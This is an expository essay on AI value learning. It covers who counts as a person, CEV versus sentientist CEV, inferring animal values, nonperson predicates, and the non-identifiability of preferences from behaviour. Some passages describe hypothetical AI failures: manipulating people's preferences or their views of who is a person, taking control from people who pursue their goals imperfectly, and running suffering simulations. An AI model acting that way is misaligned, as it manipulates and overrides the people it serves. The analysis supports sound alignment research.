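Armstrong says that a concept sometimes has one clear extension to new circumstances and sometimes has several. When there are several, an AI could ask someone which is right.

### Asking known persons who else is a person

*Extensive and Reflexive Personhood Definition* makes this questioning part of the definition. The "extensive" part is an extensional definition, which explains a concept through examples. No set of examples is complete, so the AI must keep learning from an endless supply of them. The "reflexive" part supplies them by having the AI ask those it already counts as persons who else is a person.

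The designers build in the assumptions that a person is a process the AI can usefully model, at some level, as an agent with beliefs and preferences, and that persons are better than chance at recognising other persons. They also give the AI the goal of satisfying the combined preferences of all persons, so it has a reason to find out who they are. It starts with a rough detector, such as a program that recognises human faces or one particular individual it can question. After that, it counts a being as a person if most existing persons do.

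This directly answers the problem of ancient Greece. When the first emulation appears, the AI can ask people who have seen it and thought about it, instead of extending labels made before anyone had considered the matter. The category could also come to include aliens and some animals.

The post admits that the scheme is unsafe as it stands. The AI might settle on a small cult whose members believe that only they are real people. Suppose ten of 1,000 people belong to the cult, and the other 990 think that everyone is a person. If the AI starts with all 1,000, each outsider gets 990 votes out of 1,000 and remains in the category. If it starts with only the cult, each member gets ten votes out of ten and each outsider gets none. Both answers are stable under majority rule, but only the cult's is unanimous among those consulted. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the rough detector, which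 determines whom the AI asks first.

People could also cheat by writing many simple programs that agree with them and persuading the AI that these are persons. If three people out of five vote to admit a program that always votes as they do, their majority becomes four to two. After 95 such programs, it is 98 to two. Requiring a person to have beliefs and preferences would keep out the crudest programs, but the post says that not everything the AI can model as having them is a person.

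A reader added that the AI might change what people want to make their preferences easier to satisfy. It might also change their opinions about who is a person, since excluding people who are hard to please would simplify its task. Using people's opinions from a fixed date, as Hibbard does with their ratings, would prevent this, but people could then no longer judge new cases as they arise, which is the main advantage of the reflexive definition.

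The post defends majority opinion partly on the grounds that humans, though embarrassingly slow to accept that all humans are persons, seem to accept it eventually. But an AI that acted on the majority's view in the meantime could irreversibly harm those the majority had not yet accepted. This weakens the original argument for defining "human" first, because the definition could change after the AI had begun to act.

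### Using the identification the AI already has

Armstrong himself suggested that the designers could use the AI's method of identifying people instead of writing their own. A superintelligent AI would need such a method anyway, for example to predict what happens in a city. He thought that identifying people imperfectly was easier and safer than modelling them imperfectly, but that a thorough model would be less vulnerable to unexpected edge cases.

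Most of the genetic puzzles support his view. An AI that predicted behaviour would presumably treat identical twins as two people, because they act separately, and a chimera as one, because both sets of cells belong to a body that acts as a unit. It would have no reason to treat a skin flake as a person, because a flake doesn't behave like one. It could get these cases right without anyone listing them and without relying on genes.

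But this is the world-model-first approach again, since the AI has no such method until it has learned to predict the world. It may also learn several methods, each suited to different predictions. It needs to identify human bodies to predict whether a lift will carry its passengers, which makes an emulation irrelevant, but it could treat Karl and his emulation alike when predicting the course of a conversation. *The AI is the model* argues that there is no single true level of abstraction at which collections of atoms count as humans with desires. Even if the AI identified people perfectly for every prediction, its designers would still have to choose which identification should decide whose values it learns.

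## Whether the category should be moral patients instead of humans

The definitions in the previous section are meant to pick out humans, or beings close enough to humans to count as persons. Some critics want an AI to learn instead from every being whose interests matter morally, which would add chimpanzees, and perhaps some computer programs, to the extrapolation base. Much of the argument has been about CEV, because Yudkowsky has explained why he chose its extrapolation base.

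### Why CEV starts from living humans

In 2004, Yudkowsky suggested starting with the billions of people then alive and using their extrapolated volition to decide whether to include chimpanzees later. On Arbital, he gives three replies to people who would include all mammals from the start.

One argument against including mammals in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) from the start is that the programmers might be wrong about them. If nearly everyone would decide after long thought that mammals deserve a say, CEV will give them one. If the programmers include mammals by mistake, the mistake may be permanent. Another argument is that caring about an animal's welfare doesn't commit anyone to obeying its extrapolated wishes, which could be very strange. Yudkowsky imagines animals outvoting humans and choosing a world in which they become god-emperors and rule over other, suffering animals.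 The last argument concerns fairness between people. If Maria wants to protect animals and her neighbour doesn't care about them, the programmers have no special reason to side with Maria. They should give both people equal influence, and Maria can use hers to protect animals.

Yudkowsky considers the argument from fairness particularly important because the project's contributors could use the other two to exclude everyone but themselves. They could argue that they might be wrong to think strangers deserve a say, or that strangers' extrapolated wishes might contain something horrible. But strangers can support the project, allow it or fight it, and unlike chimpanzees, they will be angry if someone seizes the future without consulting them. "Everyone now alive" is therefore a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on with little negotiation because it stands out. The same reasoning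 excludes dead people, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, because they cannot object, though the living can still decide to include them.

This reasoning doesn't explain why CEV includes powerless people. Very young children, uncontacted tribes and cryonics patients cannot support or oppose the project either. Yudkowsky would include them because they will be present in the future, their relatives might take offence, including them keeps the boundary simple, and ignoring living people who lack power seems worse than ignoring the dead. But chimpanzees will also be present in the future, and some people would take offence on their behalf. The remaining reasons are the simple boundary and the intuition about powerless people, and defenders of animals want to extend that intuition to animals.

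A commenter on the page doubted that the boundary stands out. Other people could propose equal weight for every creature that an AI can extrapolate, for all humans who have ever lived, or for future generations. If the aim is to prevent conflict, the commenter added, the natural base would give each person enough influence to remove any reason to defect. That would favour investors, researchers and regulators over infants. This objection is strong because it starts from Yudkowsky's own aim and reaches a different extrapolation base.

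### Whether human concern would protect animals

Yudkowsky expects CEV to protect animals even if they have no vote, because it considers how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people hold them. In his original proposal, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%. He doubts that most people would gain very much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could give them nearly everything else they wanted. A small minority who strongly objected should therefore be able to prevent the harm.

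A simple sum shows what this depends on, although coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would not literally add up scores. Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to allow a practice that harms 1,000 animals. Ninety of the people benefit from the practice and ten object to it.

| | Small benefit | Larger benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 90 people who benefit | 90 × 1 = 90 | 90 × 3 = 270 |
| 10 people who object | 10 × −20 = −200 | 10 × −20 = −200 |
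| **Total for humans** | **−110** | **70** |
| 1,000 animals | 1,000 × −5 = −5,000 | 1,000 × −5 = −5,000 |
| **Total for humans and animals** | **−5,110** | **−4,930** |

The humans forbid the practice if the benefit is small and allow it if the benefit is larger. The animals suffer equally in both cases, and if they are added to the sum, the practice is forbidden both times.

A system that gives determined minorities extra influence can also help malicious ones. Arbital mentions Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which representatives of different views negotiate. In the original version, a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator if they fail to agree. Thomas Cederborg gave the example of 1% of the participants sincerely wanting everyone else to live in hell, where hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99%, a breakdown in negotiations is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100)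 = −0.01. They would do slightly better to give up every resource in return for being left alone, which is worth 0. Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that this was more than enough reason to reject the random dictator as a starting point for negotiation.

Yudkowsky also takes seriously the possibility that most people would remain selfish after reflection. In 2004, he imagined that 80% of humanity might let anyone with computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them, because the voters themselves would lose nothing. In his later remedy, the AI first works out everyone's CEV, and the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors then approves or rejects it. If it is rejected, the AI repeats the process, leaving out any part of anyone's volition that would act with no concern for others if given unchecked power. The contributors' extrapolated volition then judges the second result,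 and the AI shuts down if that is rejected too. This would give such beings some protection, but it depends on the contributors' consciences.

### A CEV for all sentient beings

Moret argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023) that this kind of protection is inadequate. He proposes Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition (SCEV), under which an AI would do what all sentient beings would agree they wanted after extrapolation. A being is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Future beings would join the extrapolation base when they came into existence.

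Moret compares CEV to two deliberately bad proposals, one that extrapolates only the volition of the AI company's chief executive, and one that extrapolates only men's. Men might decide, after ideal reflection, to give women's interests the same weight as their own, but Moret argues that this possibility is not a good enough reason to accept the men-only version if one that included women were available. Moret gives the same answer to the claim that CEV will protect animals if humans, on reflection, care about them, because humans might not care enough.

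He thinks animals face a greater risk than women would under the men-only proposal, because people tend to care more about those who are close and similar to them. People have also caused immense suffering to farmed animals for the benefit of taste, which he considers almost negligible. He argues that we would trust the men-only proposal even less if men had treated women this way.

Moret also worries about suffering risks, or s-risks, events that would cause far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. A civilisation with a superintelligent AI might spread wildlife to other planets because people enjoy nature, or run detailed simulations of history that include its farms. The AI might also create programs that can suffer to do parts of its own work. Excluded humans would be less likely to suffer on this scale because they would resist and other people can easily recognise human suffering.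 A population of wild animals can go on suffering without anyone maintaining it.

Yudkowsky would leave mammals out because including them might be a mistake, while Moret would include any being with a non-negligible chance of sentience, because some chance of harm is worse than none. Yudkowsky's CEV can add chimpanzees later, but only if humans want to. Moret's SCEV would have trouble removing a class of beings it had wrongly included, because those beings would by then be helping to decide.

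On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that if humanity's extrapolated volition didn't choose to include mammals, then including them wasn't right. This relies on his theory that what is right, for a given speaker, is what that speaker's extrapolated volition would favour. People who reject the theory have no reason to accept the conclusion, and a defender of the men-only proposal could make the same argument about women.

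One objection to SCEV is that wild predators might bring violent goals into the extrapolation base, but Moret expects their potential victims' desire to avoid suffering to outweigh those goals. Another is that most people would probably vote against the proposal, but he thinks that everyone affected by an AI has a democratic claim to representation, including those who cannot vote. He adds that if past decision-makers had followed the opinion of their day, they would have excluded many powerless humans.

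His answer about predators is plausible for extreme suffering but less reassuring for outcomes that are merely bizarre, and much would depend on how the AI weighted different animals. One reader said that few people want their values to have the same weight as a mollusc's, and suggested weighting beings by how sentient they are, or letting humanity admit others by consensus.

The main argument also has a gap, because the danger of s-risks is a good reason for an AI to count animals' suffering but doesn't show that the AI should consult their extrapolated wishes about everything else. Designers could keep a human extrapolation base and add a separate rule against causing suffering. They would then have to specify in advance what suffering is and how much it matters, whereas under SCEV the beings would supply this information.

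Moret doesn't claim that anyone should definitely try to build SCEV. An AI designed to value digital minds might create vast numbers of them and fail to notice that they were suffering. A programming error that reversed the goal would also be worse if the goal had included every sentient being. Pressing for SCEV might provoke a backlash that left animals worse off than CEV would. *CEV: a utilitarian critique* expresses similarly mixed feelings. It expresses apprehension about what CEV might conclude, but accepts that cooperation means "not getting everything you want in order to avoid getting nothing at all".

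### Finding out what a chimpanzee wants

If designers include chimpanzees in the category, the AI has to learn their values. In Hibbard's method, the AI asks modelled people to rate possible futures, which doesn't work for a being that cannot understand the question. The AI would have to infer a chimpanzee's values from its behaviour, its physiology or a human who speaks for it.

Inverse reinforcement learning can in principle use an animal's behaviour, not just a person's. If a chimpanzee will press a lever fifty times for company but only ten times for fruit, it presumably values company more, at least at that moment. But behaviour can mislead, as when children who want five treats point at the wrong tray, and nobody can ask a chimpanzee what it was trying to do. The chimpanzee can also choose only among the options the experimenter offers, so no lever experiment would show what it wants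 its forest to be like in a hundred years, and it may have no view on that.

Physiology might help, because humans and chimpanzees share much of the brain machinery behind emotion. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay informally divide human values into three parts: the values humans share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. The mammalian part includes attachment, anger, anxiety and playfulness. They draw on affective neuroscience, which links emotions like these to brain structures, and particularly on Panksepp and Biven's work identifying seven motivational and emotional systems.

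Sarma and Hay would use these shared values as an AI's rough first guess about what people want. The AI would then refine the guess, for example by studying literature, films and news. A better first guess should let it learn from fewer examples, and so do less harm while learning. Sarma and Hay also hope that a very capable AI could reconcile cultures by finding the values behind their demands. In their example, one friend asks for Indian food because they want spice and another asks for Italian because they want noodles, so both may be happy with Thai.

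Sarma and Hay's paper sets aside whether and when such powerful AI will exist, and what part human feedback might play in its later development. Its central proposal concerns how an AI should begin to learn *human* values. Under this proposal, a chimpanzee's grief is useful evidence about human grief, but that doesn't put the chimpanzee in the extrapolation base. Sarma and Hay note that the line between animals people love and animals they eat is far from obvious, and that on a farm the same animal may be both. An AI that learned only from human behaviour would learn this inconsistency too.

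Measurements of the brain or stress hormones could show how a chimpanzee feels now, but not what it would want if it understood more. Moret suggests modelling an animal's mind and giving the model more knowledge and better reasoning. He admits that nobody knows what an extrapolated squirrel would prefer, but points out that humans can't work out their own extrapolated volition either. An important difference is that a human could confirm some of the results, while a squirrel could not confirm any. Yudkowsky measures how far an extrapolation has gone by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today, and someone could explain at least some results to Maria and see whether she agreed.

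Yudkowsky saw a similar problem with human infants. Nothing in a six-month-old's mind specifies that it should become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only the infant's own wishes might produce a kind of super-infant. He would let other people's wishes affect what happens to the infant. A keeper could likewise speak for a chimpanzee, and might know it very well. But the keeper's job and employer could influence what the keeper says, and an AI that relied on keepers would again be relying on human concern for animals.

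### Sentience, agency and species

Philosophers disagree about what makes a being a moral patient, meaning a being with moral status. According to *Beyond Humans*, the capacity to suffer is both necessary and sufficient. Moret claims only that there is a consensus that sentience is sufficient, which allows for beings that have moral status for other reasons. It is easier to check whether a being is human than whether it is sentient, but a category limited to humans would exclude a chimpanzee however much it suffered.

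A third possibility is agency. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, says that an AI system has agency to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. This test alone is very inclusive, since a company might pass it. Ward treats agency as one of three necessary conditions for being a person, along with theory of mind (understanding what others believe and intend) and self-awareness (which includes reflecting on one's own goals and changing them).

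Some animals may have a degree of theory of mind. Ward repeats a story about a dog that scratched at the door as if it wanted to go out, then jumped into its owner's chair when he got up. But Ward expects a person to communicate in language, which on some views would exclude animals. Being a person is a higher standard than having moral status, so a dog that failed Ward's test could still have interests that matter.

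These criteria give different results for the three test cases that are not biologically human:

| Criterion | Chimpanzee | Emulation of a person | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human species | No | Depends on whether biology is essential | No |
| Sentience | Very probably | Yes, if consciousness does not require biology | Unknown |
| Agency | Yes | Yes | To some extent |
| Ward's three conditions | Doubtful, mainly because of language | Probably | Unsettled |

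Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that consciousness depends on the right kind of computation and not on living tissue, so a sufficiently accurate emulation would be conscious. They tentatively propose that if two beings have the same functions and the same conscious experience, neither what they are made of nor how they came into existence should affect their moral status. The principle about origins conflicts with the evolutionary definition in the previous section, which included an emulation of Karl but excluded a network that engineers had trained to behave identically. Bostrom and Shulman would give the two equal status if they also had the same experiences, which identical behaviour would not prove.

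They mention two possible exceptions. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren holds that relationships can raise a being's status, which helps babies and pets. Her view would favour the family's cat over a chimpanzee that nobody cared about. Shelly Kagan holds that a severely disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because the human could easily have had typical human abilities. This view might help the woman with dementia.

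Equal moral status doesn't require equal treatment or equal political power. Bostrom and Shulman would allow a society to limit the votes of mass-produced copies, for example. They also think that some digital minds could have stronger moral claims than any human, perhaps because those minds could gain far more from the same resources. This makes more serious one critic's worry that SCEV might face a "utility monster", a being with so much at stake that its interests outweigh everybody else's. Designers could protect such a being from suffering without letting it decide everyone's future if they kept moral status separate from membership of the extrapolation base.

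Language models are the hardest case in the table. Ward finds the evidence about them "surprisingly inconclusive". They sometimes do better than people on tests of theory of mind, but small changes in the wording of a question can greatly affect their scores. In one set of tests, the best models scored above chance but well below human baselines on questions about themselves, including when their training data ended. In another experiment, models trained to make risky decisions could describe this tendency, although nothing in that training data had mentioned it. Ward knew of no test of whether a model can reflect on its own goals and change them.

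Newer models may well get higher scores, but that wouldn't show that they can suffer. Bostrom and Shulman say it is not obvious whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious to any degree. A value learner that used sentience as its criterion would therefore have to classify language models before anyone knew whether they were sentient.

The people who train language models already make decisions about animals. The advocacy group Animal Ethics argues in *Why current language models should align with the consideration of all sentient beings* that no alignment method is neutral, because somebody decides what counts as harm. If developers train a model to avoid racism and sexism but not to consider animals' suffering, they implicitly assume that it can ignore animals' interests. That is a fair criticism of any claim to neutrality. But a developer could correct the omission by deciding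 that people would want the model to consider animals, without adding them to the extrapolation base.

### People inside the world model

A further problem with the world-model-first approach is that the AI might create moral patients while it is still learning. Yudkowsky raised the worry that a model of a person might itself be a person, and he thinks the most accurate predictions may require models that detailed. He compares this to astronomy, where accurate predictions of Uranus required following a simplified Uranus from moment to moment. If asked, an accurate model of Maria would say it was conscious, for much the same reasons Maria would. An AI might build and discard trillions of these models while looking for the best one.

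Hibbard's second agent would make this worse. If it asked eight billion modelled people to explore 1,000 futures each, it would run eight trillion simulations, and some would be of terrible lives. SCEV would add simulated animals. Bostrom and Shulman use the term "mind crime" for the abuse of morally significant beings inside an AI's mind.

Yudkowsky proposes a safeguard called a nonperson predicate, a test that examines a computation and returns 0 or 1. A 0 guarantees that the computation is not a person, while a 1 means that it may or may not be one.

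| Computation | Is it a person? | Permitted results |
|---|---|---|
| Model of a planet's orbit | No | 0 or 1 |
| Statistical model of a crowd | No | 0 or 1 |
| Complete simulation of Maria | Yes | 1 only |

The AI would run only computations for which the test returned 0. Designers could use several such tests together, and a 0 from any one of them would be enough to allow a computation. Writing these tests is easier than defining a person, because they can leave difficult cases undecided. But it is also easy to write a useless test, such as one that always returned 1, which would never make a mistake but would never allow the AI to model anything. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no nontrivial nonperson predicate.

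According to a later statement of the idea, which the commenter Butnaru quotes, a useful test is hard to devise because it has to approve some very complex programs, including programs that model humans acceptably well. Butnaru adds that running the test must not itself be a mind crime. If the test had to run a simulation to find out whether the simulation was a person, it would cause the harm it was supposed to prevent.

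Theories of consciousness don't yet solve this. Bostrom and Shulman observe that many of them, read literally, imply that extremely simple systems are slightly conscious. Almost no program would pass a test that used such a theory to rule out any trace of consciousness. Bostrom and Shulman think that significant consciousness requires significant computation, which might justify approving small programs, but a good model of a person is unlikely to be small.

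One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked why designers needed to solve the problem at all, and why the AI couldn't work out the answer for itself. Yudkowsky again replied that the AI might create conscious beings in the process. Another reader suggested banning certain simulations instead of certain beliefs. The AI could then believe that Maria was a detailed, conscious person and reason about her in general terms without running a copy of her. Yudkowsky agreed that this distinction was important. Banning simulations instead of beliefs makes the safeguard more practical, but an AI that couldn't run its most detailed models might predict people less accurately.

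Someone else compared the problem to the halting problem. It has been proven that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and perhaps the same is true of determining whether a program is conscious. That wouldn't rule out a nonperson predicate, which needs to give a definite answer only in some cases, just as programmers can prove that many particular programs stop.

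Another suggestion was to save a copy of each simulated person so that the AI could run it again later. Bostrom and Shulman make a related proposal to preserve the states of early AI systems so that people could compensate the systems in future. Saving a copy might answer the complaint that the AI kills the people it simulates, but it would not undo what they suffered during the simulation.

Designers would need the predicate before the AI built detailed models of people, so they could not postpone every question about persons until the world model was complete. They would need only a partial answer, which would not have to settle whose values the AI should learn. But a test for persons might be too narrow. One reader objected that personhood seems to be a matter of degree, since he cared less about a dog than about a human and less still about a fly. If a dog's suffering matters at all,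 the AI also needs a test that would stop it from simulating a suffering dog, and such a test would leave many more computations undecided.

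## Whether complete facts about the world determine human values

Suppose the designers have decided whose values the AI should learn, and the AI has built a complete world model without harming anyone inside it. It can now predict everything these people will do. It might still not know what they want, because their behaviour depends on both their aims and how well they pursue them, and the AI sees only the combined result.

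Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this worry into a mathematical argument. They imagine an AI that already knows what a person would do in every situation, so watching the person can't teach it anything more. An AI that had finished the modelling stage of a world-model-first approach would know just as much about human behaviour.

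### Three explanations of a slice of cake

The argument divides a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function, *R*, gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner, *p*, is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including the person's reasoning, habits and mistakes. Formally, a planner takes a reward function and returns the policy, π, that the person follows:

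*p*(*R*) = π

The AI knows π and has to find *p* and *R*. This is like recovering two numbers from their product. If the product is 12, the numbers could be 3 and 4, or −3 and −4.

Suppose, for example, that Maria always chooses cake over salad. At least three pairs of planner and reward function would make her do this:

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
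| Maria is rational and values cake | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| Maria is anti-rational and values salad | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward |
| Maria is indifferent | 0 | 0 | Always picks cake |

An AI that thought Maria was rational would bring her cake. If it thought she was anti-rational, it would bring her salad, and if it thought she was indifferent, it would have no reason to bring her anything. Watching her for longer wouldn't show which assumption was right. If she crossed town to buy cake, she could be anti-rational and going further out of her way to avoid what she wants. If she said that she loves cake, that wouldn't settle it either, because speech is also behaviour, and an anti-rational speaker would say the opposite of what served her.

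Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour does not rule out any reward function. Any reward function fits Maria's behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores it and does what she does. They call the proof trivial, but the consequences for an AI that has to act are serious. Suppose Maria can be served cake or salad, and her favourite is worth 1 to her and the other −1. If the AI always serves cake and she wants salad, she gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If it tosses a coin, she gets 0 on average, a loss of 1, whichever she prefers. No other way of choosing has a smaller worst-case loss. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues generalises this by showing that, whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which the loss is at least half the largest possible.

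The same ambiguity makes manipulation hard to recognise. Suppose the AI could give Maria a drug that made her choose salad. It might conclude that the drug had changed what she wants, or that she still wants cake and the drug stops her from choosing it. Both accounts correctly predict what she does with and without the drug. Armstrong and Mindermann would say that the AI has overridden her if it puts her in a situation where she does badly by her own reward function, but the AI can apply this test only if it already knows that function. They also point out that an AI that knew the function and wanted to maximise it would have a reason to take control away from Maria whenever she pursued it imperfectly.

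### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right pair

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. An AI could likewise choose the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and by this measure all three explanations of Maria are very simple.

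Any pair that fits Maria's behaviour can reproduce it in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward function, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour alone. Suppose the shortest program for her behaviour takes a million bits. The indifferent pair needs only those bits and a brief instruction to ignore all rewards. For the rational pair, the AI can use the copycat function that Kosoy's agency measure has to guard against. The anti-rational pair needs two minus signs as well. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* therefore includes among the simplest explanations of human behaviour that people are always fully rational, that they are always fully anti-rational, and that they have no preferences.

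A sensible friend's explanation would be much messier. Maria likes cake but also cares about her health, and she gives in more easily when she is tired. A full account would need the size of every such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When researchers studied the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, participants differed on which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible account of Maria therefore seems to contain information that isn't in her behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be more complex than the three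 simple pairs.

This last step is a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the case. The sensible account is complex, but so is the shortest program for everything Maria does. If her brain works by planning towards rewards, that program might contain the sensible account. The indifferent pair would then be slightly longer than the sensible account, because it would have to include the same material.

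Even so, simplicity would not help much. The AI could reverse every reward in the sensible account and have the planner reverse them back, which would add only a few bits. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, ten extra bits would make the reversed account about 1,000 times less likely than the sensible one. But differences this small depend on the programming language, and the reversed account might be shorter in another reasonable language.

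The argument may seem too strong, because a similar one applies to physics. The universe can be described by an initial state and a set of laws, or by an "initial state" that contains its entire history and laws that do nothing. Physicists don't usually worry about this, and both descriptions agree about what actually happens. The choice matters more for a value learner, because it tries to maximise one part of its explanation, the values it attributes to a person. Two explanations that make identical predictions about Maria can therefore lead the AI to treat her in opposite ways.

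Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't avoid the problem either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still ranks the indifferent pair among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but it would allow mixtures of them, such as one in which Maria is indifferent in half of all situations and perfectly rational in the rest.

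### What the brain adds to the evidence

A complete world model includes Maria's brain as well as her behaviour, so the AI could look at how she makes her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which this would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, a very strong hand. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She might want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have decided from his manner that he has the tens. These two possible reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

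Her reasoning would differ in the two cases. If she wants money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants Bob, she estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. Somebody who could read her reasoning would know which she wanted, even though she makes the same move.

This is a strong reply to anyone who takes the theorem to mean that values are unknowable. It also counts against the hypothesis that Maria is anti-rational. If she were working out what she most wanted and then doing the reverse, some part of her brain would presumably have to do the reversing, and neuroscientists could look for it. An AI that knew the brain's mechanism could consider only the few reward functions that correspond to something in the brain, instead of every possible one.

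But the AI can read Alice's reasoning only if it knows which of her brain states represents her chance of winning. Neurons don't have helpful names, as variables in a program might, and Armstrong and Mindermann stress that working out what the brain's "symbols" mean is a problem in its own right. In a comment under Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless there was also a function that took a snapshot of the brain and returned its beliefs, preferences and biases. Lewis's principles and Ku's charity condition are attempts at such a function, and neither comes from the brain model.

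Even if every brain state were correctly labelled, somebody would still have to say which mechanisms count as valuing. Sotala distinguishes "wanting", which is close to craving, from "liking", which is close to enjoyment. They involve distinct neural processes, and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. Rats normally neither want nor like intensely salty food, but when deprived of salt, they begin to want it even before they have tasted it in that state and found that they now like it.

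Sotala bases his definition of human values mainly on liking, because his intuition is that the values that matter to people involve enjoyment, while wanting without liking is more like an undesired compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. Others choose differently. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Literature Review*, which covers 22 writers on human values and AI safety, reports that Luke Muehlhauser divides human motivation into a system that uses a model of the world, a system that repeats whatever worked before, and a system closer to reflexes, and that Muehlhauser suggests using only the first as a basis for CEV.

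Suppose Maria craves cake that she no longer enjoys. A perfect brain scan could measure both the craving and the lack of enjoyment, and everyone could agree on the measurements. The AI would still need a normative assumption, such as Sotala's preference for liking, to decide whether to count cake among her values. That assumption might be excellent and most people might accept it, but it has to come from somewhere other than the scan.

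### What reward learning can and cannot recover

Most practical methods of reward learning assume something about the planner. A common assumption is noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better options more often but sometimes make random mistakes. This assumption rules out the anti-rational and indifferent explanations, but it doesn't make the reward function unique.

Suppose an AI has to find the rewards for three possible actions in each of ten situations, or 30 rewards in all. In each situation, the probabilities of the three actions add up to 1, so any two determine the third. Behaviour therefore supplies only 20 independent numbers, and the designers have to add ten more restrictions, for instance by assuming that doing nothing has a reward of 0 in every situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if such an assumption is wrong,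 the model can fit behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards. The model's predictions about changed circumstances may then be wrong too.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out exactly what remains uncertain when the AI already knows the planner, how the world works and how much the person discounts the future. Attach any number Φ to each situation, and change the rewards as follows:

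new reward = old reward + γ · (expected Φ of the next situation) − Φ of the present situation

Here γ is the factor that reduces future rewards. The person will behave the same way under the old and new rewards, so an observer cannot distinguish the two from any amount of behaviour.

For example, suppose Karl sometimes walks home through a café, and going in and coming out are each worth 0 to him. Let Φ be 10 in the café and 0 elsewhere, and let γ be 0.9. Under the new rewards, going in is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and coming out is worth −10. The −10 comes one step later, so it is discounted to −9, and the total is still 0. The difference between the old and new rewards matters only if the AI can change the building. If it had learned the new rewards, it could lock the café and leave Karl trying to get in, because each attempt would score 9 and he would never get the −10 for coming out.

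More encouragingly, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also reports that some predictions about new circumstances are reliable even when the rewards are uncertain, and that watching experts who plan over different periods can reveal their rewards and how they discount the future. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites evidence that modelling people's systematic irrationality can give better estimates of their rewards than assuming perfect rationality.

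Researchers can also assume that they know the reward and infer a person's beliefs or biases. If a tennis player gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the player's choice of serve is evidence about what they believe. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses this approach to infer biases in what drivers pay attention to. The method worked on simulated drivers in real traffic scenes, but it still needs validation on human behaviour in more tasks. Studies like these show that researchers can infer rewards from beliefs and biases, or the reverse, but they still have to supply one of the two first.

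A complete world model would help with some other difficulties. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how far an observer can predict an agent's choices in new settings when the agent's own picture of the world remains partly uncertain. An AI with a complete model would know what Karl would do in those settings, but it still would not know how much of his behavior reflects his aims and how much reflects mistakes.

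### Whom the assumption fits

In principle, people have the same problem as the AI, yet they usually agree about what a friend wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong has suggested that designers could have the AI make such an assumption about regret. If Maria eats the cake and later wishes she had chosen the salad, the AI would treat the cake as a mistake and her regret as evidence about her real reward function. Turchin and Denkenberger object that someone might have a disorder that made them regret every choice, in which case their regret would not be evidence of what they value.

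A reader of Armstrong's post proposed looking for biases by comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people tend to discount the future more heavily in their actions than in their stated preferences, which may be a sign of bias. Armstrong found this useful. The reader accepted that the AI would still need some labelled examples of what counts as a bias, though perhaps fewer.

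These are sensible assumptions about typical adults, but they work less well for some of the test cases:

| Assumption | Typical adult | Newborn | Adult with severe dementia | Chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices roughly match wants | Often true | Makes very few choices | Confusion may look like preference | Plausible for familiar options |
| Regret reveals mistakes | Often true | Shows no recognisable regret | May have forgotten the choice | Hard to tell from frustration |
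| Approval is less biased than action | Often true | Cannot approve or disapprove | May contradict earlier approval | Cannot comment on a plan |

Newborns show no regret, so an AI that took the absence of regret as a sign of good judgement would conclude that they never make mistakes. Methods that assume a person behaves in a fixed way also fit children poorly, because children are still learning how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption and treats the person as a learner. This should suit a child better, but it would be a poor guide to someone whose abilities were declining.

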